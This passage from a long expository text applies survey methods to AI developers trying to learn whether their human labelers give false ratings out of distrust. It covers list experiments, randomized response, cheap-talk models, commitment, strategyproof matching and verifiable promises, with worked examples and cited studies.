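Unlike most academic researchers, a developer may already have the answers to the control items in its own records. If the short list included having worked last Sunday, the developer could look that up and subtract it from a labeler's count, and with enough such items could work out the sensitive answer. A labeler who already distrusts the company may think of this. The control items should therefore concern things the company can't know, and no labeler should see both the short list and the long list built from it. An independent survey team that never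 gives the developer individual counts would add protection.

Several tests can reveal problems after the survey. The simplest is to check for unusual numbers of people at or just below the extreme counts. According to *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024), such tests depend on knowing which answer people want to hide. Most labelers would presumably hide having given false ratings, but some may belong to a group chat where sabotage earns respect, and they might prefer to claim it. If the embarrassing answer differs between subgroups, the tests can indicate lying where there was none.

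### Checking the answers against real votes

Researchers can rarely check a list experiment's estimate against the truth, because they use the method when the truth is hard to get. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, found an exception in Mississippi. In November 2011 the state voted on a "personhood" amendment to its constitution, which declared that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that only 44% of likely voters planned to vote against it, but 57.6% of voters did. Other contests on the ballot showed no similar gap between poll and result, so many opponents had probably hidden their views.

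The researchers chose 19 counties and telephoned people listed in official records as having voted, of whom 2,655 took part. Each answered one or two indirect questions and then a direct one, except for a small group who got only the direct question. The official results gave the true vote in each county, but not for each person.

The short list contained four things that people might have done in the past two years: discussing politics with family or friends, voting for Governor Phil Bryant, paying union dues, and giving money to the conservative Tea Party movement. Few people both pay union dues and give to the Tea Party, which helped reduce the variance. The long list added voting yes on the amendment. The average number of items reported was 1.544 for the short list and 2.106 for the long list, which implies that 56.2% voted yes and 43.8% voted no. The actual no vote in these counties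 was 65.3%.

Some respondents took part in an *endorsement experiment* instead. The interviewer asked half of them for their opinion of Governor Bryant, and asked the other half the same question after mentioning that he had campaigned for the amendment. If the second group rates him lower, some of its members presumably opposed the amendment. No individual answer reveals a vote, but researchers need a statistical model to estimate a share of voters from the difference in ratings.

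Another group used randomized response, in which a coin toss hides each answer. People said yes if their coin had come up heads or if they had voted yes. Of those who answered, 31.5% said no. About half of the no voters should have got heads and said yes, so doubling the figure gives an estimate that 63% voted no.

The table gives each method's average error across the 19 counties, after weighting for differences in who answered. A negative number means the method underestimated the no vote. The typical error is the root mean square error, in which overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out as they do in the average.

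| Method | People asked | Average error | Typical error | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | −23.6 points | 24.2 points | 19% |
| List experiment | 1,352 | −14.9 points | 16.8 points | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | +6.9 points | 11.8 points | under 1% |
| Randomized response | 943 | +4.0 points | 7.5 points | 13% |

The list experiment removed only about a third of the direct question's error, and it failed a test of its assumptions. About 5% of people with the long list reported all five items, while 2% of those with the short list reported all four. The first share shouldn't be larger than the second, because anyone who has done all five has also done the four on the short list. The gap was too large to be due to chance, and the researchers couldn't explain it.

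Randomized response came closest, but it had problems too. About 8% of people said no to a practice question about voting, though everyone in the sample had voted and should have said yes. When the interviewers asked how the first coin had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads, so some may never have tossed it. Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the result assuming that some people had just said heads, and their estimate of the no vote fell from 63% to 54.9%, which is still better than the direct question.

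They also picked counties where opposition to the amendment was unusually high for places that voted so Republican, because they expected more people there to hide their vote. The direct question's error is therefore not typical of surveys in general. Only 5.3% of people responded, and they may have voted differently from those who didn't. Weighting barely changed the results, but the voter file contained little to weight by and lacked most people's dates of birth. The large gaps between methods are hard to dismiss, since similar people answered all four kinds of question. It is less certain which method came closest to the truth, because that depends on the sample having voted like everyone else.

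In a South African study, a list experiment gave less accurate estimates than direct questions. Haber, Harling and colleagues (2018), in *List randomization for eliciting HIV status and sexual behaviors in rural KwaZulu-Natal*, surveyed 483 people in an area where a research institute held HIV test records. According to those records, 32% of the study population was HIV-negative. The direct question gave an estimate of 47%, and the list experiment 56%. The researchers also asked whether people had refused that year's HIV test. About 15% had, but the list experiment gave an estimate of 55%, compared with 13% from the direct question.

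Shame can't explain such a large error on a question that people answered accurately when asked directly. Haber and colleagues suspect that participants found the counting hard to understand or that the survey team had trouble administering it, although participants practised with a question about brushing their teeth and counted on their fingers behind their backs. The design also increased the effect of counting mistakes on the estimate. In a standard list experiment both groups count, so some of their mistakes cancel. Here the comparison group answered each item separately, so it had no counting mistakes to offset those of the other group.

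An endorsement experiment might suit a developer better for estimating how many labelers distrust it, since distrust is an attitude. The developer could ask labelers what they think of a new appeals process for rejected work, and tell a random half that the company's management proposed it. Lower support in that half would suggest distrust of management, without anyone having to admit it. One such question wouldn't be enough, though. In equal samples of 940, the Mississippi endorsement question had standard errors about twice as large as those from randomized response, and researchers recommend asking several questions. The experiment also wouldn't show whether distrustful labelers had falsified any ratings.

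### Thirty years of comparisons

Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment that anyone had run by the end of 2017. They found 487, and analysed 264 in which they had both a list estimate and a direct one, and the researchers expected people to misreport in a particular direction. As mentioned earlier, the biases were typically under 10 points, but they varied a lot by subject:

- People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes and leaders by an average of 14.2 points in 21 studies. The researchers expect about half of all such biases to fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points.
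- People understated vote buying by 8.4 points on average in 19 studies.
- People seemed to overstate voting by about 7 points in 10 studies, but the average was too uncertain to rule out zero.
- Questions about racial prejudice showed no clear bias. If anything, people claimed to be more prejudiced when asked directly.

The bias may be too small to justify a list experiment for most questions about AI feedback. Few people will hide which of two summaries they prefer, for example. The large biases appeared where people feared someone with power over them, so a list experiment makes more sense for asking labelers about the company that pays them.

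Many of the studies were too small. In 98 of the 264, a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to detect a bias reliably. *Unraveling honest responding* found that only 52% of the list experiments it reviewed reduced bias. In the rest, the method may not have worked, there may have been little bias to remove, or the sample may have been too small to show a reduction.

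List experiments rarely seem to fail the test that the Mississippi list failed. Of the 166 with enough information to test, 160 passed. Blair and colleagues caution that researchers may not publish the ones that fail, and that small studies may pass only because the test can't detect much in them.

### When people miscount

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments to test whether Russians were lying when they told pollsters that they supported Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, people given a list of three other politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average. When the list also included Putin, the average was 1.92, which implies that 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they did. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the team concluded that his popularity was mostly real. However, the team also came to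 doubt its method, which makes the study a useful warning for developers.

When the team repeated the survey in 2020 and 2021, the lists gave figures 9 to 23 points below those from the direct question. This gap does not by itself show that fear had spread as the government became more repressive, because the team also found large gaps with *placebo* lists, in which the added item was a politician nobody had a reason to lie about. The later article, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023), reports that 56% of Russians said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, who had died in 2016, while the list gave 34%. For the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982, the figures were 61% and 39%.

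The gap for Brezhnev probably reflects *artificial deflation*, respondents' tendency to miss more items as the list gets longer, since Russians were presumably not hiding their true opinion of him. Artificial deflation would also explain much of the gap for Putin, and Frye and colleagues think he was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. A new survey in June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, found a similar gap for Putin (84% and 63%). Replacing the other politicians with ordinary statements, such as reading several newspapers a week, made the gaps for Putin and Castro even larger.

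This finding also weakens the strongest result in the meta-analysis. If lists understate support for popular leaders, some of the 14.2 points that seemed to result from fear may instead result from counting errors.

Careless respondents can create the opposite error. Suppose that nobody has falsified a rating out of distrust, but 10% of labelers pick a number at random. They average 2 on the short list, where answers range from 0 to 4, and 2.5 on the long list, where answers range from 0 to 5. This adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the difference between the two lists' averages, so the developer concludes that 5% of its labelers have falsified ratings. Random answers pull every estimate towards 50%, which raises estimates of rare behaviour and lowers estimates of common behaviour. Falsifying ratings out of distrust is probably rare, so a developer who ignores carelessness could easily overestimate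 it.

A developer should include a placebo list for this reason. The added item could be being born in January, February or March, which is true of about a quarter of people and which few would hide. If the placebo estimate is far from 25%, such as 10% or 40%, the developer shouldn't trust the estimate for false ratings either. Subtracting the placebo's error from that estimate isn't a reliable correction, because the size of the error may depend on how common the item is. Frye and colleagues also recommend asking some people directly about the control items, to check how many people say that none or all of the items apply to them.

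### What a developer can find out

A recent survey of online workers is a good model for surveying labelers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 2,500 people on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. They asked 504 people directly and gave the other 1,996 a double list. Each list had three control items, one common, one moderately common and one rare, which they had selected in two pilot surveys. Participants had to get a practice count right before they started, and no more than about 5% reported the maximum on either control list. The lists passed the tests for design effects.

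When asked directly, 11.3% of respondents said they had used AI. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a confidence interval from 9.7% to 18.7%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that few people were hiding their AI use.

The researchers then checked actual behaviour by matching 408 other workers' ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records. They found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help with at least one study. All 408 used ChatGPT weekly, as did about 63% of the workers who had taken the survey. If the 408 were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of the workers on the platform had used AI help at some point, about three times the list estimate. They may not have been typical, since they were experienced workers who had agreed to share their histories, but the gap is hard to explain by selection alone.

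Forgetting could explain much of it, because ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions. Some workers also may not have thought of a quick question to a chatbot as help. A list experiment can't correct either problem. It removes one reason for a false answer, the fear that somebody will trace it, and only for people who understand and believe that the list hides their answer. People may remember a false rating they gave weeks ago just as poorly, so a developer should ask about a short, recent period.

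Respondents may trust lists more than randomized response to hide their answers, which would be an advantage of lists despite the Mississippi results. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) used a double list for an online survey partly because earlier research had found that respondents trust randomized response less. People who distrust the developer may be especially suspicious of instructions to toss a coin and say yes.

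If the survey works, the developer can estimate how many of its labelers have given false ratings but would deny it. Suppose that the list estimate is 35% and that 20% of a separate group of 1,000 labelers admit to false ratings when asked directly. The difference is about 15% of labelers, which is 43% of all those who have given false ratings. The confidence interval for the 15% runs from about 4% to 26%. A labeler who falsified one rating counts the same in these figures as one who falsified hundreds. The developer can use the figures to decide whether distrust is a serious problem, or repeat the survey after changing its rules, though only a large change would show up. It can't use them to remove the false ratings from its data, because labelers report only a count, which makes it safe to answer honestly but also hides which of them lied.

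## Making promises about feedback that people can believe

A developer that learns how many of its labelers give false ratings out of distrust will probably respond with a promise, such as that no manager will see individual ratings or that nobody will lose work for disagreeing. Whether this helps depends on *commitment*, the developer's ability to bind itself to a stated use of the reports in a way respondents believe. Without commitment, even well-meaning people will tell a developer much less than they know.

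### How much a costless message can convey

Suppose a nurse advises a developer on how much detail a chatbot should give about drug doses, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (everything). She knows which level would suit patients. The developer doesn't, and considers every level equally likely. The developer wants the level that suits patients, while the nurse wants it slightly higher, by an amount $b$. She can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what such a message can convey.

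She can't just state the right number. If the developer took her at her word and $b$ were 0.05, she would say 0.55 when the right level was 0.50. A developer who expected this would subtract 0.05, so she would add 0.10, and so on. She can only be believed about a range, such as "fairly low", and the developer then picks the middle of it. For her to name the correct range, she must be indifferent between two neighbouring midpoints whenever the right level lies exactly on the boundary. Because she leans upwards, each range has to be longer than the one below it by $4b$. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the length of the first of $N$ ranges as

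$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N},$$

and $N$ ranges are possible only if this is positive. With $b = 0.05$, three ranges are possible and four are not. The cuts fall at 2/15 and 7/15, or about 0.13 and 0.47. At the first cut the nurse would like 0.183, and the two nearest midpoints, 0.067 and 0.3, are equally far from that.

The variance remaining after the message measures how much the developer still doesn't know. It is 0.083 with no message, and the three ranges reduce it to about 0.016. With $b = 0.2$, only two ranges, split at 0.1, are possible, and the variance is still about 0.061. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, the developer learns nothing from the message.

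The nurse loses too. Her average loss is the remaining variance plus $b^2$, as Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) note in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*. With $b = 0.05$, that is 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if she could bind herself to tell the exact truth.

An imagined disagreement can have the same effect as a real one. Suppose the nurse wants exactly the right level but believes that the developer will quietly set the chatbot 0.05 below whatever her answer implies. She then faces the same choice as before and sends the same vague message, so the developer loses the same information, even if it had meant to follow her advice in full.

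The direction of the model's results is more reliable than the exact figures, because the model strictly allows only one message. Goltsman and colleagues report that a conversation over several rounds can convey some information with a gap of up to about 0.35. In the laboratory experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people playing the game also often reveal more than the theory predicts.

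### What a binding rule adds

Goltsman and colleagues also calculated how much better the developer could do with outside help. A third party could hear the nurse's report in private and recommend a setting, which the developer would be free to ignore, or both sides could agree in advance on a binding rule. The best binding rule gives the nurse the setting she asks for, up to a limit of $1-b$. She has no reason to exaggerate, because she gets what she wants unless it is above the limit. The table shows the developer's average squared error for three gaps, calculated from their formulas.

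| Gap $b$ | One message, no commitment | Third party, advice only | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |

The adviser helps only by adding noise to what it passes on, which makes exaggeration less tempting, and it hardly helps when the gap is small. Binding the developer cuts the error at $b = 0.05$ to about a seventh.

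The developer will want to break the rule afterwards. When the nurse asks for 0.55, the developer can work out that the right level is 0.50 and would rather use that. The developer can work this out only because she answered honestly, so if she foresees that the developer will break the rule, she won't answer honestly.

Much of the theory of honest reporting assumes that people can believe the designer's promises. The *revelation principle* lets a designer consider only rules under which people tell the truth. If people would lie under some rule, the designer can replace it with one that asks for the truth, works out what each person would have said under the old rule, and does what the old rule would have done. But this requires the designer to ignore everything else it learns from the truthful reports. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, explain that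 when a designer can't promise to do so, a person may have reason to misreport under the new rule.

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that a weaker form of the principle holds when a designer who can't fully commit deals with one person. The designer can still ask directly for the truth, and telling it is still one of the person's best replies, but the person may sometimes lie. Some lying can be part of the best available arrangement because it leaves the designer unsure whom it could exploit. A working-paper version, Bester and Strausz's *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, indicates that the result doesn't extend to several people, so a developer with thousands of labelers can't rely on it.

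Doval and Skreta take a more practical approach, in which the designer also chooses how much to learn. For example, a developer that wants to know which labelers can cope with violent material might have an outside counsellor assign the tasks. The developer would never see the individual answers, so it couldn't misuse them.

### Information that people expect to regret giving

A labeler who admits that she can cope with violent material may be given nothing else from then on. A colleague who could do 40 careful comparisons an hour may do 30, because he expects a fast week to become next month's quota. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, in which people hide information they expect someone to use against them later. It is a form of distrust of use, and it requires only that the developer be free to change its terms.

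*Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) shows how an employer with many workers can partly overcome their reluctance to reveal their abilities. In the model, the employer can bind itself only for the current period, but every worker sees when it breaks a promise, and those who haven't yet revealed their abilities then refuse to. The employer therefore keeps its promises as long as it expects to gain more from future revelations than it would save by breaking them. In the best arrangement, a new group of workers reveals its abilities in each period, so the employer always has future revelations to lose. The employer also pays most of the reward early, so that workers rely less on its promises.

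A developer could copy parts of this by starting with a small round of questions, showing what it did with the answers, and only then asking about more sensitive matters. It could also pay a bonus with the task instead of promising better work later. Ekmekci and colleagues also suggest that organisations with commitment problems encourage employees to talk to each other, because people can't react to a broken promise until they hear about it.

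Some data work is organised in the opposite way. Workers like Katya, the former content marketer, can't punish a client they can't identify, and a client whose project is about to end would lose little future information by breaking a promise. Workers therefore have less reason to believe what such clients promise about their answers.

### When honesty is the best reply and people still lie

A developer who solves the commitment problem could adopt a *strategyproof* rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. The best evidence on how people would respond comes from systems that match students to schools and doctors to hospitals. Many of these use *deferred acceptance*. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and no place is final until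 the process ends. Listing an ambitious first choice therefore never hurts an applicant's chances at their lower choices.

People's true preferences are usually hard to observe, but in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found a case where they are fairly obvious. Applicants to psychology graduate programmes in Israel ranked funded and unfunded places in the same programme separately. The funding was prestigious and came with no conditions. The organisers kept the rankings secret and repeatedly told applicants that a false ranking could only hurt them. Even so, 137 of the 704 relevant lists (19.5%) put an unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

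When the researchers telephoned applicants after the 2015 match, only 29 of the 53 who had submitted an obviously false list admitted it. Most of those who explained why said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve them, and only three mentioned misunderstanding or mistrusting the system. This is weak evidence that mistrust is rare, because the callers said they were acting for the system's administrators.

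American medical students behave similarly. Hassidim and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Rees-Jones in which 17% of 579 students said the list they submitted to the national residency match didn't reflect their true order of preference, and 5% gave strategic reasons. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 students a paid version of the task just after they had submitted their real lists. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals worth between $7.50 and $50 in gift cards, and 23.3% failed to rank them in order of value.

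Almost all of these students, 97.3%, trusted the organisers to run the real match honestly. Those who did were 5 percentage points more likely to answer truthfully in the experiment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only about 46 distrustful students, the true difference could have been anything from about −8 to +18 points. The study shows that many people misreport even to an organiser they trust, but it provides very little evidence about how people behave when they distrust the organiser.

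Honesty was even rarer in an experiment with parents, who usually fill in school applications. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found that only 26% of parents ranked schools truthfully under deferred acceptance, although 88% of all participants had passed comprehension quizzes. Participants with higher scores on a reasoning test were less truthful, whereas Rees-Jones and Skowronek had found the opposite among medical students. Rates in earlier experiments range from 16% to above 90%, so the level depends a lot on the design. Deferred acceptance protected parents from most of their false rankings, which made no difference to the school they got. A false preference label has no such protection, because the developer trains on the label itself.

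Clearer explanations help somewhat. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, gave 542 people one of five descriptions of the same rule. One group learned the procedure step by step, and 76% of them could work out a result without mistakes at the first attempt. Yet they scored only 56% on a test of whether they understood that honesty was safe, against 54% for people who had learned almost nothing about the rule. The best description left out the procedure and made two points:

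- Other people's rankings and the priorities determine which prizes you could get.
- You then receive whichever of those prizes you ranked highest.

People who read this scored 71% on the test and ranked the prizes honestly 59% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had almost no information. Honesty differed sharply between people who scored above roughly 75–80%, who were honest in most rounds, and the rest, who were honest about half the time. A developer should therefore explain why lying can't help and test whether labelers have understood, rather than rely on a diagram of its training process. Even a perfect explanation works only if labelers believe it describes what will happen.

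### Who seems to be asking

A promise affects an answer only if it changes what the respondent believes about the person they have in mind while answering. That person is often the interviewer. Blair and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which answers varied with the interviewer's race, gender or apparent religiosity.

The apparent sponsor of a survey also matters. Marcus Tannenberg's analysis of the Afrobarometer surveys found that people who mistakenly thought the government was behind the survey gave more favourable answers about the government, mainly in less democratic countries. These beliefs weren't randomly assigned, however, and a government's supporters may also be more likely to assume that it runs surveys. If a developer asks labelers about management on the same website that assigns their work, many will assume that management reads the answers, even if the introduction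 says otherwise.

In a 1995 review of experiments, Eleanor Singer and colleagues found that assurances of confidentiality improved responses slightly when the questions were sensitive and made little difference otherwise. Elaborate assurances can also backfire. In earlier experiments by Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz, people who read one expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part. A long promise suggests that the person asking sees something to worry about. Three paragraphs about encryption would make sense before a question on falsified ratings but would make a request to compare two recipes look suspicious.

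### What a sceptic could check

In school admissions, officials have broken announced rules for years before anyone noticed. Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, describe how officials in Washington, D.C., let politically connected families bypass the school lottery in 2015. Outsiders can't distinguish such violations from honest mistakes like the one in Gothenburg, Sweden, where a new system miscalculated distances to schools in 2020 and assigned nearly 450 pupils wrongly.

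Sirguiado and Xie call a departure from the rule *safe* if it benefits somebody and what each participant sees could still have resulted from following the rule, given some set of honest reports from the others. Whether safe departures exist depends on how much the organiser discloses. If everyone sees the full list of who got which place, nobody can safely depart from deferred acceptance. If people see only their own place, two rival procedures are harder to break unnoticed. The organiser should therefore choose the rule and what to publish together.

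AI feedback does poorly by this standard. A labeler sees only her own ratings and, months later, the finished model. Almost any model is consistent with some set of ratings from the thousands of other labelers, so she could detect almost no departure from the announced rule. The common promises differ mainly in how much of the process they make visible.

To address fears about confidentiality, a university or polling firm can collect the answers and give the developer only totals. Sceptics can check that the organisation exists and, if both sides publish the contract, what it may pass on. They can't see whether it complies, though a firm that depends on its reputation has more to lose from a leak than from disappointing one client. The arrangement doesn't restrict how the developer uses the totals, but the contract could require a visible result, such as adopting the majority's view on ten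 listed policies. Respondents could then check this by asking the chatbot test questions.

**Outside audit.** An auditor can compare the training records with the announced rule, which labelers cannot do. A sceptic can check who pays the auditor, whether the developer can block publication, and whether past reports ever contained bad news, but she still has to trust the auditor about the records. Penalties make the promise stronger. If breaking the rule is worth $1 million to a developer and the audit would catch it one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to deter it. A contract that pays this money to the respondents would also give them a reason to look for breaches.

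**A right of appeal** is less common in lists of promises, but a labeler can test it by using it. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), an experiment with 1,022 participants, 28% of reports were truthful without appeals and 39% with them. According to the paper, there is less scope for such a change under deferred acceptance, where honest reporting is already the best strategy. For labelers, the useful version would let them appeal a dismissal for disagreeing with the majority to someone other than the reviewer who flagged them.

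**Opting out of training.** Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only in limited cases, such as when they submitted one as feedback. It then began asking users of its personal plans whether to allow training, with the switch already set to allow it. If a user agreed, Anthropic would keep their conversations for up to five years; otherwise, it would keep them for 30 days. OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off, and excluded business customers by default. These terms applied in late 2025, but companies revise them often, so a developer should show respondents the dated version that applies to their answers.

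Ratings can be an exception to the opt-out. Under OpenAI's terms at that time, a user who had opted out still allowed the company to train on a whole conversation if she clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Someone who opts out because she distrusts the company may not expect that, and if she finds out later, she has a good reason to stop rating. She can see that her opt-out setting hasn't changed, but she has no way to check whether her conversations stay out of the training data. Opting out can also skew the data that remain, as happened when photographers left Unsplash.

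A user who sees a deleted conversation disappear from her history can't check whether copies remain in backups, and deletion doesn't remove the conversation's influence from a model that has already learned from it. Google's terms in 2025 allowed it to keep Gemini conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even after the user deleted them. A court may also stop a developer from deleting data as promised. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order covered new conversations until that September. A believable promise would state a deadline for deletion and list the exceptions, including court orders.

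**Publishing how answers were used** is the promise that people can check most thoroughly. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) considers admissions in China, where students can use published cutoff scores to check their own results. It warns that complicated rules confuse people, who then see inconsistencies and lose trust even if officials made no mistake. A developer could publish the vote totals for each comparison, the label it derived from them and the weight it gave that label. A labeler who chose A would then know that something had gone wrong if the totals showed no votes for A.

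However, the details that make checking possible can also expose people. If only two labelers rated a comparison and the totals show one vote each way, either of them can work out how the other voted. Publishing totals only for comparisons with many raters would reduce this risk, but it would also make it harder for each labeler to notice that her own vote was missing. The developer has to decide whether its respondents fear exposure or misuse more, and it can ask them through a third party. If they mainly fear exposure, adding noise to their answers on their own devices may work better than any promise, because they no longer have to trust the developer to keep their true answers secret.

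## Protecting each answer with randomized response

*Randomized response* randomly changes some answers before the developer receives them, so that no single answer reveals what a person really thinks, but researchers can still estimate the share of people who hold each view. A leak or a court order can then expose only the randomized answers. The mathematics is sound, but the method has often failed in surveys because people don't follow the instructions.

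### A spinner that nobody else sees

The method dates from 1965, when Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed giving each respondent a spinner. Suppose a developer again wants to know how many of its labelers have given false ratings out of distrust. The spinner can land on either of two statements:

- "I have given a false rating because I distrusted the company" covers three-quarters of the circle.
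- "I have never given a false rating because I distrusted the company" covers the other quarter.

The labeler spins in private and says yes if the statement she lands on is true of her, or no if it isn't. She doesn't say which statement it was. A yes can therefore come from someone who has given false ratings and landed on the first statement, or from someone who hasn't and landed on the second.

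Let $\pi$ be the true share of labelers who have given false ratings, and $p$ the chance of landing on the first statement. The share who say yes is then

$$\lambda = \pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p),$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\lambda + p - 1}{2p - 1}.$$

With $p = 0.75$ and 40% saying yes, this is 0.15/0.50, or 30%. To check, if 30% of labelers have given false ratings and three-quarters of them say yes, they make up 22.5% of all labelers. A quarter of the other 70% also say yes, which adds 17.5% and brings the total to 40%. If $p$ were 0.5, half of the labelers would say yes whatever the truth, so the answers would contain no information.

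The noise makes the estimate less precise. Its variance with $n$ respondents is

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n(2p-1)^2} = \frac{0.24}{0.25\,n} = \frac{0.96}{n},$$

whereas a direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a variance of 0.21/n. The developer needs about 4.6 times as many labelers for the same precision. With 1,000 labelers, the standard error is 3.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the honest direct question and 5.7 for the list experiment in the earlier example.

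If people lie when asked directly, the extra noise may be worth accepting. With 1,000 labelers, the spinner has the smaller total error once the direct question is off by more than about 2.7 percentage points. In Warner's example, the true share is 60%, but one in ten of those people deny it when asked directly. A spinner with $p = 0.7$ then has only 40% of the direct question's mean squared error. His comparison assumes that everyone tells the truth when using the spinner, but he said that whether they do is an empirical question.

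Many later surveys use a variant called *forced response*. A die or spinner tells some people to answer truthfully and others to say yes, or no, whatever the truth is. If the chance of a forced yes is $f_y$ and the chance of a forced no is $f_n$, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\lambda - f_y}{1 - f_y - f_n}.$$

A spinner that forces a yes a quarter of the time and a no a quarter of the time is statistically identical to Warner's with $p = 0.75$. Some surveys leave out the forced no to keep the instructions simple. Anyone who follows the instructions and says no in such a survey must be answering truthfully, so the design protects only the people who say yes.

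### How much one answer gives away

Before a labeler answers, the developer in the example would put the odds that she has given false ratings at 3 to 7. If she says yes, the odds are multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, which is 3 here, and rise to 9 to 7, a probability of 56%. If she says no, they are divided by 3 and fall to 1 to 7, or 12.5%.

Computer scientists call a guarantee of this kind *local differential privacy*. It is a bound, written epsilon (ε), on how much any one submitted answer can reveal, and "local" means that the noise goes in before the answer leaves the person. For Warner's spinner,

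$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is ln 3, or about 1.1, when $p = 0.75$. A smaller epsilon means more privacy. The bound holds however much the developer already knows about the labeler, provided it can't see where the spinner landed. The forced-response design without a forced no has no finite epsilon, because a no is conclusive.

The table shows the price of privacy when the true share is 30%.

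| Chance $p$ | Epsilon | One answer changes the odds by a factor of | Sample needed, compared with an honest direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 20 times |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 7.3 times |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 3 | 4.6 times |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 4 | 3.1 times |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 9 | 1.7 times |

Each row covers a single answer. If the developer asked the same labeler the same question ten times, with a new spin each time, the epsilons would add up to 11. Ten matching answers would change the odds by a factor of about 59,000.

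### When people don't follow the instructions

Suppose that one labeler in five distrusts the spinner and says no wherever it lands. The share who say yes falls from 40% to 32%, and the estimate falls from 30% to 14%. If half the labelers do this, only 20% say yes, and the estimate is −10%. The same behaviour would distort the results of a direct question less. If one labeler in five always said no and the others were honest, the estimate would be 24%. The randomized-response formula subtracts the yes answers expected by chance and doubles what remains, so it also doubles the effect of any missing yes answers.

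People who always say no may have nothing to hide. In *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments and found that randomized response often produced lower estimates than direct questions, often less accurate ones, and in several studies negative ones. They traced the problem to respondents' concern that others would mistake an innocent answer for an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or the researchers described it that way. A small change to the procedure eased this concern and reduced the problem, especially among people who were more worried.

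A model in Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, helps to explain why innocent people behave this way. A respondent dislikes lying, and she also dislikes being thought guilty. Suppose that honesty is worth $a$ to her, that being thought certainly guilty would cost her $s$, and that half of all respondents are guilty. If everyone answers honestly, a yes makes the interviewer believe she is guilty with probability $p$, and a no with probability $1-p$. Saying no when the truth is yes therefore saves her $s(2p-1)$ and costs her $a$, so she stays honest only if

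$$a \ge s(2p-1).$$

With a direct question, $p$ is 1, and her dislike of lying must be at least as strong as her dislike of suspicion for her to answer honestly. With $p = 0.75$, it only needs to be half as strong. The same condition applies to an innocent respondent who lands on the second statement, since her honest answer is also yes and looks just as suspicious. The spinner doesn't help a respondent who thinks the interviewer can see it, because she expects her answer to reveal as much as it would to a direct question.

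Blume and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory. People with something to hide answered truthfully more often with the randomized question, but the answers conveyed less information overall than answers to a direct question, because the noise removed more information than the extra honesty added. A developer who sees more admissions after introducing a spinner therefore may not be learning more.

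Some people ignore the instructions when told to give an answer that isn't true of them. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), in *Pouring water into wine*, describe a 1982 experiment by Edgell, Himmelfarb and Duchan, who secretly controlled the random device and so knew which answer each person had been told to give. Between 4% and 26% of respondents disobeyed when told to give an embarrassing answer. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, found in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults that respondents were unable or unwilling to use the procedure properly.

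### Testing the method with dice

The most thorough test compared answers with actual behaviour. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, recruited 6,505 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and analysed 6,152 of them. The workers earned $1 for a survey and could win another $2 by rolling a virtual die. They played one of two games:

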